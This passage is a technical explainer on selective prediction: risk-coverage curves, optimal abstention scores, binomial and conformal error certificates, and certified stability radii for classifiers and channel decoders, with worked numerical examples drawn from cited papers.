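| 5 | 0.88 | Yes | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.81 | Yes | 17% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.74 | No | 29% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.66 | Yes | 25% | 12.5% |
| 9 | 0.58 | No | 33% | 22% |
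| 10 | 0.52 | Yes | 30% | 30% |

The curve need not fall steadily as the decoder answers less. Here, cutting coverage from 60% to 30% doubles the risk.

The area under the curve (AURC) is the average of the ten risks, 0.212. The ideal order, with all the errors last, has an area of 0.065, and a random order averages 0.30. Cattelan and Silva's normalised version puts the ideal order at 0 and the random order at 1, so this score's normalised area is (0.212 − 0.065)/(0.30 − 0.065) = 0.63. The one error at confidence 0.95 contributes two thirds of the raw area, because it counts at every coverage from 30% upwards. The area weights confident mistakes heavily, which suits a system that will answer rarely. For a system that always runs at 90% coverage, the risk at 90% is more informative.

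### The best score at a fixed coverage

Coverage is often fixed in advance, for example because a slower decoder can take only a tenth of the traffic. The best policy is then to answer the inputs with the highest true probability of being right. Let A be the set of inputs above a threshold t on that probability, and B any other set that occurs equally often. The decoder is right with probability at least t on inputs only in A, and at most t on inputs only in B. These two groups occur equally often, so A has at least as many right answers as B. Any score that ranks the inputs in the same order selects the same set, even if the score is not calibrated.

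Quantum physicists call this kind of abstention post-selection, and they discard experimental runs that a decoder may have corrected wrongly. *Machine Learning Optimal Quantum Error Correction Thresholds* (Seip, Colmenarez and colleagues, 2026) gives the quantum version of the result. A syndrome leaves four possibilities for one stored qubit: no change, a bit flip, a phase flip or both. For each possibility, an exact decoder adds up the probabilities of all the physical errors that lead to it, and it accepts the run if the largest of the four totals exceeds a threshold. No rule that discards the same share of runs or less has a lower error rate among the runs it keeps.

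Abstention rules must be compared at the same probability of discarding a run. Seip and colleagues refute an earlier theorem that instead fixed the number of discarded error patterns. In their counterexample, two rules discard equally many patterns. The threshold rule discards 10% of runs and gets 98.0% of the rest right, while the other rule gets 98.9% right, but only because it discards 19.9% of runs.

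The theorem by Seip and colleagues is too broad as stated. It also covers a "split" rule, which requires the decoder to be confident about the bit flip and the phase flip separately, and this rule is not optimal. Suppose each part needs a probability above 0.8. A syndrome with probabilities 0.81 and 0.81 passes, although the combined answer is right only 66% of the time, while one with 0.79 and 1.00 fails, although its answer is right 79% of the time. If the two syndromes are equally common, accepting the second instead of the first lowers the error rate and leaves the discarded share unchanged. Seip and colleagues used the split rule in their simulations with a transformer decoder, so the decoder could probably do slightly better with the plain threshold.

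Those simulations still support using a confidence threshold for large codes. Accepting only runs with no detected errors becomes impractical as codes grow, because such runs become exponentially rare. Larger codes help only when the physical noise is below a critical rate. Below that rate, the share of runs discarded by a confidence threshold shrinks as the code grows, and the exact probability of the best answer tends to 1 for nearly every syndrome. In the simplest noise model, the network's critical rate was 17.2%, compared with 18.9% for optimal decoding. Seip and colleagues attribute the gap to insufficient training at the larger code sizes.

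### Acceptance as a likelihood-ratio test

A learned decoder rarely has the exact probability that its answer is right, so it needs a score that ranks inputs in nearly the same order. In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh (2025) treat acceptance as a test between two hypotheses, that the answer is right and that it is wrong. The test uses p_c(x), the distribution of inputs the classifier gets right, and p_w(x), the distribution of inputs it gets wrong. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, accepting an answer only when the ratio p_c(x)/p_w(x) exceeds a threshold accepts the fewest wrong answers for any given share of right answers rejected.

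Ranking outputs by this ratio gives the same order as ranking them by the probability of being right, because the odds of being right equal the ratio multiplied by a constant, the overall accuracy divided by the overall error rate. In the three-copy code, split votes make up 25% of the right outputs and 96.4% of the wrong ones, so the ratio is 0.259. Multiplying it by 0.972/0.028 gives odds of 9 to 1 that an output with a split vote is right.

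The largest softmax probability is an optimal score if each probability is correct given the whole input. Heng and Soh state that the classifier only needs to be calibrated, but that is a much weaker requirement. Decoder B meets it with a constant confidence of 0.70, which can't be used to rank outputs.

The ratio is more useful as a guide to building new scores. Heng and Soh split the labelled training images into those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong. For a new image, they measure how close the network's internal features are to each group. One version uses the nearest neighbours in each group, and another uses distances to the average features of each class, scaled by how the features vary. They then add the margin between the two largest logits.

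They tested these scores on two image classifiers and one text classifier. CLIP matches images to written descriptions, and EVA learned from the labelled photographs of ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes. The shifted test sets include sketches, artistic renditions and corrupted photographs, each mixed with ordinary ImageNet images. Heng and Soh call this covariate shift because the appearance of the images changes and the classes do not. They did not check that the probability of each label given the image stays the same. The table gives normalised areas, where lower is better:

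| Score | CLIP, average of seven image sets | EVA, average of four image sets | Amazon reviews, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest probability | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Logit margin | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Nearest neighbours plus margin | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |
| Class distances plus margin | 0.177 | 0.157 | 0.401 |

For CLIP, more than four fifths of the improvement comes from replacing the largest probability with the logit margin, which needs no training data. Heng and Soh left the temperature at 1, so a better temperature might achieve some of that improvement too. The distance scores add a smaller gain on images and almost none on reviews. They need labelled examples, but not many. With 1% of the ImageNet labels, the nearest-neighbour version for CLIP still slightly beat the margin alone on ordinary ImageNet images, and with 0.1%, about one image per class, it matched the margin.

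A system can have a low normalised area and still make many errors. When corrupted photographs are added to the test set, EVA's raw area with the margin score rises from 0.023 to 0.055, while its normalised area barely changes, from 0.161 to 0.163. Relative to the best possible ranking, the score ranked the outputs about as well as before, but more of them were wrong. Mixing clean and corrupted images may also help the scores a little, because a score that is generally lower for corrupted images leads to those being withheld first.

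### The gap to the ideal curve

The ideal classifier that Rabanser and Papernot use for comparison accepts every right answer before any wrong one. If a real classifier's accuracy at full coverage is a, the ideal accuracy is 100% up to coverage a and falls as a/coverage beyond that. They call the shortfall at each coverage the selective-classification gap, and trace it to five sources:

| Source | What causes it | What can reduce it |
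|---|---|---|
| Noise in the labels | The input doesn't determine the answer | Cleaner or repeated labels; for true ambiguity, nothing |
| Limited capacity | The classifier can't represent the best rule | A larger model, or training on a stronger one's outputs |
| Ranking error | The score puts inputs in the wrong order | Ensembles, or scores that use internal features |
| Sampling noise | The evaluation set is small | More validation data |
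| Optimisation and shift | Training stops short, or the inputs change | Training for robustness, reweighting, adaptation |

No selector can close all of this gap. In the three-copy code at 97.2% coverage, the ideal makes no errors, while the best real rule must accept most of the split votes and has a selective risk of 2.6%. The confidence is already exact here, so the whole gap comes from channel noise.

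The five terms are more useful as a checklist than as a sum. Rabanser and Papernot state that their sum is at least as large as the gap, but their capacity term misses some errors. For example, suppose a classifier always answers 1, and 1 is right 40% of the time for every input. At 40% coverage the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 40%, a gap of 60 points. The noise term is 40 points, and the capacity and ranking terms, as defined, are both zero. The gap can be split exactly into two parts: the distance from the ideal to the best possible ordering of this classifier's answers, and a ranking part, the distance from that ordering to the one the score produces, which only a better score can reduce.

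On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, while temperature scaling left it largely unchanged. Some calibration methods can make selection worse. Histogram binning replaces all the scores in an interval with one value, so the decoder has to choose at random among the tied outputs. Rabanser and Papernot also advise against methods that rescale each class separately, because these worsened the ranking in earlier experiments.

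In their tests with corrupted images and with tissue scans from a different hospital, the gap widened under shift and grew with the strength of the corruption. EVA's results suggest caution in interpreting this, because a gap measured in accuracy can grow just because the classifier makes more errors, even if its score ranks them as well as before. Reporting the normalised area too would help show whether the score itself has deteriorated.

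### Easier subsets

Abstention changes which inputs count towards a result, so results from systems that abstain are easy to misread. Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) built SIFT, a verifier that judges whether a language model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. They rewrote some of the reasoning in ways that should not affect the verdict. SIFT changed its verdict in 10% of cases, compared with 28% for the best single competing detector, but it also declined to judge 51% of the reasoning traces.

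The traces it judged were easier than the ones it withheld. At full coverage 32.1% of its verdicts were wrong, compared with 20.3% at 45% coverage, so about 42% of the verdicts on the other 55% of traces would have been wrong, which is close to guessing on a yes-or-no question. The ranking was also poor among the least confident verdicts. Withholding the least confident 15% raised the error rate on the rest to 33.5%, so the withheld verdicts were wrong only about 24% of the time.

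Mohammad and colleagues made the fairer comparison, in which SIFT and a simple ensemble of detectors both answered 70% of traces. SIFT's overall score was 0.64 and the ensemble's was 0.62, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.21). The exact figures warrant some caution because the main text reports tests on eight language models, while an appendix mentions only two small ones. Either way, two selective systems are comparable only at the same coverage and on the same inputs, and a single selective risk means little without the error rate at full coverage.

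### Worse subgroups

An average improvement can also hide a group for which abstention makes matters worse. Suppose a speech decoder handles 900 inputs from ordinary sessions and 100 from sessions with a displaced electrode, and a threshold withholds about a quarter of them:

| Sessions | Inputs | Error rate if it answers all | Answered above the threshold | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
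| Ordinary | 900 | 10% | 700 | 2% |
| Displaced electrode | 100 | 30% | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 12% | 740 | 4.1% |

The overall error rate falls by two thirds, but a user with a displaced electrode gets fewer answers, and those answers are less reliable. This happens when a decoder's confident mistakes are concentrated in one group, for example because it relies on a pattern that fails for that group. In 2021, Erik Jones, Shiori Sagawa and colleagues found on image and text datasets that abstention can widen differences in accuracy between groups, and that withholding more outputs can lower accuracy for some groups.

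If the confidence score were the exact probability of being right, raising the threshold would remove each group's least reliable answers first, so selective risk could not rise in any group recognisable from the input. A rise in such a group's risk is therefore a sign that the score ranks answers in the wrong order.

Later work turns this into a test that doesn't require naming the groups in advance. Rabanser and Papernot draw on a 2025 result about multicalibration, which means calibration within many overlapping subgroups as well as overall. The result is that a model's being multicalibrated is equivalent to its being able to predict its own errors accurately. A developer can therefore train a second model on held-out data to predict where the decoder will be wrong. If the second model predicts errors better than the decoder's own confidence does, the ranking can still be improved on the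 inputs where the two disagree.

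## Certifying the error rate of what is answered

The selective risk on a risk-coverage curve is an estimate, and it can be badly off when the sample is small. A decoder that gets 5% of its answers wrong will make no errors in 30 answers about one time in five, and its curve will then show zero risk. Picking a threshold because its measured risk is low makes the estimate even more optimistic. A certificate gives an upper limit on the risk that holds for at least a stated share of calibration sets, usually 95%.

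### The exact binomial limit

Suppose nobody used the calibration examples to choose the decoder, the score or the threshold. Of these examples, n pass the threshold and k of those n answers are wrong. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, k follows a binomial distribution. The Clopper–Pearson limit, published in 1934, is the error rate u at which so few errors would be just barely plausible:

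P(Bin(n, u) ≤ k) = δ.

Here Bin(n, u) is the number of errors in n answers when each is wrong with probability u, and δ is the failure probability the designer accepts. The true selective risk exceeds u for at most a fraction δ of calibration sets.

With no errors, the left side is (1 − u)ⁿ, so n error-free answers certify a risk of at most ε when (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ. At 95% confidence δ is 0.05. For ε = 10%, ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4, so the decoder needs 29 answers. For ε = 0.1% it needs 2,995. As a rule of thumb, n error-free answers certify a risk of about 3/n. Each error raises the number:

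| Errors among the answers | Answers needed to certify 10% | To certify 1% | To certify 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 46 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 61 | 628 | 6,294 |

Only answered inputs count towards certifying the error rate. The three-copy code with abstention answers 73% of its inputs, so collecting 299 answers takes about 410 labelled inputs.

### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

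A designer usually wants the most permissive threshold that is still safe, and has to test several to find it. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a procedure for this:

1. Freeze the decoder and its confidence score.
2. List the candidate thresholds from strict to permissive, without looking at the calibration data.
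3. On fresh labelled examples, count the answers and errors at the first threshold and compute the binomial limit.
4. If the limit is no higher than the target, move to the next threshold. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, certify nothing.

Here is a hypothetical run with 1,000 calibration examples, a target of 5% and 95% confidence:

| Threshold | Answers | Errors | Measured risk | Binomial limit | Result |
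|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 3.1% | Pass |
| 0.95 | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 3.6% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 600 | 18 | 3.0% | 4.4% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 750 | 30 | 4.0% | 5.4% | Fail, stop |
| 0.70 | 850 | 31 | 3.6% | 4.9% | Not tested |

The certified threshold is 0.90. The limit at 0.70 is also below 5%, but the designer cannot use it because the procedure stopped at 0.80.

Because of this restriction, the procedure has at most a 5% chance of certifying any unsafe threshold, meaning one whose true selective risk exceeds the target, however long the list is. Nobody knows which threshold on the list is the first unsafe one, but the draw of the calibration set does not affect which it is. That threshold passes its test with probability at most 5%, and if it fails, the procedure stops before reaching any later ones. The argument also works if the true risk goes up and down along the list.

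The usual alternative is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the failure probability equally among the tests and lets the designer use any threshold that passes. With five thresholds, each test gets 1%. The limit at 0.90 then rises to just over 5%, so the best certified threshold is 0.95 and coverage falls from 60% to 40%. In the experiments in *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021), fixed-order testing certified considerably more than Bonferroni. The paper also extends both methods to many other kinds of error. Fixed-order testing is older, and *Recommendation Systems with Distribution-Free Reliability Guarantees* (2022) cites a 2003 paper by Wiens for it.

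The first threshold on the list shouldn't be too strict. If it lets through only 20 answers, they are too few to certify a 10% error rate even if all are correct, and the procedure ends immediately. Angelopoulos and colleagues drop thresholds with fewer than 25 answers. That minimum is enough for their target of 15% at 90% confidence, which 15 error-free answers would meet, but too low for 10% at 95%. Choosing the starting threshold on separate data is safest, because choosing it on the calibration set makes the testing order depend on that set. A designer who is unsure where to start can begin at several points and divide the failure probability among them.

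In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) instead find the threshold by binary search and divide δ by the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they used about 5,000 labelled images to certify a risk of 1% with 99.9% confidence. The network then answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Their proof treats each threshold as fixed in advance, but every threshold after the first depends on earlier results and so on the calibration labels, a gap that fixed-order testing doesn't have.

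Correcting for many tests can considerably raise the certified limit on the error rate. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) compared five scores for a CIFAR-10 classifier at up to 21 thresholds and three sizes of calibration set, and applied a Bonferroni correction for 315 rules. With 1,000 calibration images, the chosen threshold on the entropy score accepted 846, of which the classifier got 15 wrong. The corrected limit was 4.03%, but it would have been 2.7% for one threshold fixed in advance. On the test images, 2.05% of the accepted answers were wrong.

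With 250 calibration images, two scores based on distances between internal features could not certify a 5% error rate at any threshold. Correcting for 315 rules raises the number of error-free answers needed to certify 5% from 59 to 171, so even a score that made no errors would have had to accept more than two thirds of the images.

### How often a certificate can be obtained

The binomial limit can also be used to calculate in advance how likely a decoder is to earn a certificate. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this probability availability. For a decoder with true selective risk r, it is the probability of making no more errors in n answers than the certificate allows.

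With 29 answers and a target error rate of 10%, a decoder passes only if it makes no errors. A decoder with a true error rate of 5% is well within the target, but it gets all 29 right only 23% of the time. With 179 answers, it can make up to 11 errors and still pass, which it does about 80% of the time.

Priye and colleagues extend the calculation to separate certificates for several groups, such as software tools or types of patient. In their example, the target is a precision of 90%, or a selective risk of at most 10%. The probability that any certificate is wrong is at most 5%, divided equally among the groups, and each group should have an 80% chance of obtaining one:

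| Groups | True selective risk | Answered examples needed per group | In total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 5% | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 5% | 600 | 300,000 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 | 670,350 |

The number of labelled examples needed depends far more on the margin between the true risk and the target than on the number of groups. Going from one group to fifty multiplies the number needed per group by 2.5, but shrinking the margin from five percentage points to one multiplies it by 30, because the number grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin. A decoder that only just meets its target is therefore very hard to certify, and improving the decoder may be cheaper than labelling more data.

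The 80% applies to each group separately. If the groups pass independently, the chance that all fifty pass is 0.8⁵⁰, or about one in 70,000. A system that can launch only when every group is certified needs many more examples than the table lists.

Planning for the average number of answers can also mislead. Suppose a decoder never errs and answers half of its inputs, and the designer labels 58 inputs to get 29 answers on average. Priye and colleagues show that the expected certified coverage is then 27.6% instead of 50%, because the decoder often answers fewer than 29.

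They also measured certified coverage, the share of inputs answered under a certificate, for a language model that calls software tools and makes 83% of its calls correctly. With one certificate for all calls, coverage was 79% at a target precision of 80%, but only 17% at a target of 90%. Separate certificates for four categories of tool reduced these figures to 41% and 9%. Splitting inputs into groups can also raise coverage, because each group can have its own threshold. For a film recommender with a target of 80%, splitting the traffic into two groups raised coverage from 65% to 79%.

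Merging small groups makes certificates easier to obtain, but a certificate for the merged group no longer bounds the error in each part. On a dataset of user requests from 18 scenarios, forbidding merges across scenarios cut coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points. A less drastic option is to divide the failure probability δ unequally, giving more to groups close to passing. The total guarantee is unchanged if the shares are fixed in advance and add up to no more than δ. In simulations that set the shares from a small planning sample, this raised average coverage by about one percentage point. None of these certificates covers inputs from a different distribution, as Priye and colleagues' experiments with shifted data confirm.

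### Split conformal prediction

Binomial certificates bound the error of a single answer chosen by the decoder. Split conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers, and bounds the probability that the right one is missing. Angelopoulos and Bates give the steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer y fits an input x, such as −ln of the probability that the network gives to y.
2. Compute this score for the right answer to each of n calibration examples.
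3. Multiply n + 1 by 1 − ε, round up to a whole number j, and use the j-th smallest calibration score as the threshold.
4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

With 19 calibration examples and ε = 10%, the threshold is the 18th smallest score, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. Including the score of the right answer for the new input makes 20 scores. If every ordering of these scores is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20. The set omits the right answer only if the new score ranks 19th or 20th, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. Ties can only lower this probability.

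The proof assumes nothing about the network except that the calibration and test scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) states this assumption conditional on the training data, so the calibration examples cannot be used in training. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are some dependent ones. For example, if a channel's noise level changes from day to day, packets from the same day are dependent, because one noisy packet suggests that the others are noisy too. They are still exchangeable if the calibration packets and the new packet all come from that day in random order. The guarantee does not cover a receiver calibrated on Monday and used on Tuesday.

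The probability is also an average over calibration sets, as *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) notes for its radiotherapy plans. With independent examples and no ties, the probability of omitting the right answer varies between calibration sets, following a beta distribution whose spread depends only on n and ε. Angelopoulos and Bates find that with 1,000 calibration examples and a 90% target, the prediction sets typically contain the right answer between 88% and 92% of the time.

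That is close enough for many purposes, but small error rates vary much more in relative terms. With 2,000 calibration examples and ε = 0.1%, the prediction sets omit the right answer 0.1% of the time on average. For one calibration set in twenty, the true rate is above 0.24%, and the designer can't tell from the procedure whether theirs is one of them. A binomial certificate limits how often the true rate can exceed the target, so it needs more data for the same target.

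### Conformal Decode-or-Erase

Song and colleagues also use their conformal sets to decide when the radio receiver has received enough symbols to decode a packet. Their decoder is a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. It processes the packet one symbol at a time, and at several checkpoints it forms a new set of candidate messages from the symbols received so far. The receiver commits to a message at the first checkpoint where the set contains exactly one, and declares an erasure if there is no such checkpoint.

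The designer divides the permitted error ε among the checkpoints, so that checkpoint t receives ε_t and the shares add up to ε. The proof has three steps:

1. By the conformal guarantee, the set at checkpoint t omits the true message with probability at most ε_t.
2. If the receiver commits to a wrong message at checkpoint t, the set there contains only that message, so it omits the true one.
3. A wrong commitment therefore requires at least one set to omit the true message. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most the sum of the ε_t, which is ε.

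Fixed-order testing doesn't need to divide its failure probability across tests because it stops at the first failure. But this receiver stops at the first success, so every checkpoint adds another chance of accepting a wrong message.

The shares can differ between checkpoints. With ε = 10% and eight checkpoints, an equal split gives each 1.25%. Song and colleagues suggest giving larger shares to later checkpoints, for example in proportion to their position, which gives the first 0.28% and the last 2.2%. This makes early commitments harder, but more packets get through by the deadline.

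The receiver was tested on simulated packets with 16 possible messages, each a random sequence of 32 symbols, on a channel with Gaussian noise. The calibration set had 2,000 packets. At ε = 10% with eight checkpoints, the equal split erased 53% of packets and the split that favours late checkpoints erased 46%. Both had an undetected error rate near 1%.

Song and colleagues attribute the large margin below 10% to the finite calibration set, but with 2,000 packets that effect should be small. A more likely reason is that when a set lacks the true message, it often doesn't contain exactly one wrong message. If the set is empty, for example, the receiver reads on or erases the packet instead of giving a wrong answer. This would also explain why the erasure rate never falls much below ε, even when the signal is strong.

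At ε = 5% and a moderate noise level, the receiver's undetected error rate was 1.2%. It decided 48% sooner on average than the same spiking network reading the whole packet, which got about 4% of packets wrong. A version that stopped once its set was small enough, and never erased, had an error rate of 7.9%, above the target. A conventional receiver with an optimal decoder and a checksum made no errors but always used the full packet. Preventing errors therefore took a more accurate decoder than the spiking network, as well as the full packet.

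The size of the calibration set also limits how small the target ε_t can be. If ε_t is below 1/(n + 1), step 3 of the conformal procedure requires a score beyond the largest one, so the threshold is infinite, the prediction set contains every message, and the receiver can't commit to one. With 2,000 packets, the minimum is 0.05% for a single checkpoint. If ε is split equally over eight checkpoints, it must total at least 0.4% for all of them to be usable.

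Ultra-reliable radio links are meant to have error rates around one in 100,000. A single checkpoint would need 99,999 calibration packets to certify that rate, and eight equal checkpoints would need 799,999. A binomial certificate at 95% confidence would need about 300,000 error-free answers, three times as many as the single checkpoint, because its guarantee holds for 95% of calibration sets instead of on average.

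### Undetected errors and wrong answers

Song and colleagues' bound on the undetected error rate also implies a bound on the selective risk, because

selective risk = undetected error rate / (1 − erasure rate).

The receiver erases 46% of packets and commits to a message for the other 54%. Its certificate bounds undetected errors at 10% of all packets, so up to 0.10/0.54 = 18.5% of the committed messages could be wrong. The measured undetected error rate was about 1%, which corresponds to a selective risk of about 1.9%, far below that limit. If the receiver erased 90% or more of the packets, every committed message could be wrong without violating the bound.

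The same problem arises whenever a system treats a conformal set with one member as an answer. In Mariya's English tests, 23% of the sets contained a single option, so the 90% target alone would allow 0.10/0.23 = 43% of those options to be wrong. For the Arabic questions, the share was 5%, so the target would allow all of them to be wrong.

A designer who needs a bound on selective risk can combine the two methods by setting the thresholds with the conformal procedure, freezing them, and then running the receiver on fresh labelled packets. Suppose the receiver commits to 540 of 1,000 packets and gets 10 of those wrong, which matches the rates that Song and colleagues measured. The binomial upper limit on selective risk is then 3.1% at 95% confidence, a far more useful certificate than 18.5%.

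### Retries

When the receiver erases a packet, the sender transmits it again, and the new attempt can also end in a wrong commitment. Let u be the undetected error rate of one attempt and e the erasure rate. If attempts are independent and have the same rates, the probability that the final message is wrong is

u + eu + e²u + … = u/(1 − e).

This is the same ratio as before, so with unlimited retries the bound on the final error rate is also 18.5%. Most of the increase comes from the first few attempts:

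| Attempts allowed | Bound on wrong deliveries | Packets still undelivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 46% |
| 2 | 14.6% | 21% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 18.5% | 0% |

In practice, attempts may not be independent, because whatever made the first one fail can persist. Suppose half of the packets go over a clear channel and always arrive correctly. The other half go over a bad channel, where each attempt has a 10% chance of an undetected error and an 80% chance of an erasure. On the first attempt, the average undetected error rate is 5% and the average erasure rate is 40%, so the formula gives a predicted final error rate of 0.05/0.60 = 8.3%.

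If the bad channel lasts through all the retries, half of the packets sent over it end in a wrong delivery (0.10/0.20), and the final error rate over all packets is 25%. First-attempt figures don't measure this final rate, but a designer can follow independent test packets through all their retries, count the wrong deliveries, and apply the binomial limit to that count.

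## Computing a radius within which the answer cannot change

A stability radius has to be computed for each input, whereas a bound on the error rate covers many inputs at once. For a decoder that always picks the nearest codeword, computing the radius only requires counting.

### Half the distance between codewords

The distance of a code is the smallest number of positions in which two different codewords differ. If the distance is d and fewer than d/2 bits flip, the received string is still closer to the sent codeword than to any other, so a nearest-codeword decoder corrects the errors. The three-copy code has distance 3, so its decoder corrects any single flip.

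This rule starts from the sent codeword, which the receiver doesn't know. The radius in a runtime record has to start from the received string. Let a be the number of positions in which that string differs from the nearest codeword, and b the number for the second nearest. Changing r bits raises a by at most r and lowers b by at most r, so the answer stays the same if

r < (b − a)/2.

For 111, a is 0 and b is 3, so the answer stays the same after any one flip. For 110, a is 1 and b is 2, so a single flip can change it.

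Many receivers get real numbers instead of bits. Suppose the sender transmits a 1 as three copies of +1 and a 0 as three copies of −1, and the values 0.9, 1.1 and −0.2 arrive through Gaussian noise. The best decoder adds them to get 1.8 and outputs 1 because the sum is positive. The smallest change that brings the sum to zero lowers each value by 0.6. The radius is the Euclidean length of this change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is 0.6 × √3 = 1.04. All radii below are Euclidean lengths unless they count flips.

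A learned decoder doesn't inherit such a radius, because the argument depends on the decoder's decision rule as well as on the code. A network can agree with the nearest-codeword rule on every test input and still change its answer very close to one of them. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking* that such changes are easy to find deliberately but rarely occur by chance, so tests with random noise can easily miss them. Checking exactly whether a network keeps its answer throughout a region is NP-complete for the widely used ReLU networks, which makes it far too slow for large networks in live use.

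### Certifying a radius with random noise

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network by replacing its single answer with a vote over noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the standard procedure:

1. Choose a noise level σ, and train the network on inputs with this much added noise.
2. Make 100 copies of the new input, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy, and note the network's most common answer.
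3. Run the network on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for that answer.
4. From this count, compute the binomial lower limit p on the probability that a noisy copy gets the answer. The limit is too high with probability at most α.
5. If p is above one half, return the answer with the radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Otherwise abstain.

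Step 3 needs fresh copies because the votes that picked the winner would tend to exaggerate its share.

The proof, which assumes nothing about the network, uses the overlap between two clouds of noisy copies. If the input shifts by a length r, its cloud shifts too, but most of the new cloud covers the same region as the old one. The winning answer loses the most votes when the network's decision boundary is flat and perpendicular to the shift. In that case, its probability falls from p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which stays above one half as long as r is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). Cohen and colleagues prove that no larger radius can be certified from p alone.

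The decoder that adds three values has this kind of flat boundary, so smoothing recovers its true radius of 1.04. With σ = 0.5, a noisy copy of the values above gets the same answer with probability Φ(1.04/0.5) = 0.981, and 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.981) = 1.04. With 100,000 votes, the lower limit on this probability is typically about 0.980, which certifies a radius of 1.03.

If all n votes agree, the lower limit is α^(1/n). For 100,000 votes and α = 0.001, this is 0.99993, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is 3.81. With σ = 0.25, the radius is about 0.95. These settings cannot certify a larger radius, even for a decoder that gives the same answer to every input.

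| Unanimous votes | Lower limit p | Radius at σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999993 | 1.09 |

If 99% of 100,000 votes agree, the radius is 0.57, and if 51% agree it is only 0.003. Below about 50.5% the procedure abstains.

With many possible answers, randomized smoothing can abstain even when one answer is clearly ahead. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) points to a second formula from Cohen and colleagues, (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where p is a lower limit on the leading answer's probability and q is an upper limit on the runner-up's. If p is 0.45 and q is 0.10, this certifies a radius of 0.14 at σ = 0.25. The failure probability α then has to cover both limits.

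More noise allows larger radii but makes the input harder to classify. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with σ = 0.25 was correct on 67% of images, and both correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49%. With σ = 1, it was correct on 44%, and both correct and certified at a radius of 3 on 12%. A change of length 1 could turn one black pixel white, or alter 1,000 pixels by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

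Two conditions are easily left out when the radius is recorded. The radius applies only to the answer that wins the vote, so the system must deliver that answer and not the network's answer to the original input. Also, α applies to each input separately, so at α = 0.001 a receiver that certifies a million packets may return an average of up to 1,000 radii that are too large.

### One pass instead of 100,000

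Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 100,100 runs of the network, which lasted 110 seconds on a single graphics card. Newer hardware is faster, but that number of runs per input would still be impractical for most radio receivers.

A designer who knows how quickly the network's scores can change needs only one run. The Lipschitz constant L of a network is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input. As Brau and colleagues explain, the answer cannot change within a radius of

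(top score − second score) / (√2 × L).

This resembles the argument for codewords. The radius is the top score's lead over the runner-up, divided by the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink, which is √2 L if the scores have Lipschitz constant L. If the top two scores are 2.0 and 0.6 and L is 1, the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99, and the guarantee has no failure probability.

The difficulty is finding a small enough L. Multiplying the layers' constants gives a valid L, but often one far larger than necessary. Ten layers that can each double a change give L = 1,024, which shrinks the radius from 0.99 to 0.001. The true constant may be much smaller. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together the layers leave every input unchanged, so the true constant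 is 1.

Designers therefore build networks from layers that cannot enlarge a change in their input. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains layers that preserve lengths exactly, and scales to between one and two billion parameters. It leaves out attention, the central operation of transformers, because attention's Lipschitz constant is hard to control.

The transformer-based channel decoders that Lei and colleagues tested have no finite Lipschitz constant L from received signal to answer, because they also take in the syndrome, which can jump whenever a received value changes sign. A Lipschitz radius could at best cover changes too small to flip any sign. Smoothing avoids this problem because it works for any decoder.

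Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, propose a smoothing-based check that needs less computation. It uses 50 noisy copies to choose the answer and one more run to accept or reject it. They set the acceptance threshold on unlabelled calibration inputs so that, on average, for at most 5% of future inputs the check accepts an answer that a change within the radius has altered.

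| Method | Runs per input | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 100,100 | A radius for this input, with a small failure probability |
| Smoothing, Zargarbashi and colleagues | 2,000 | The same, usually with smaller radii |
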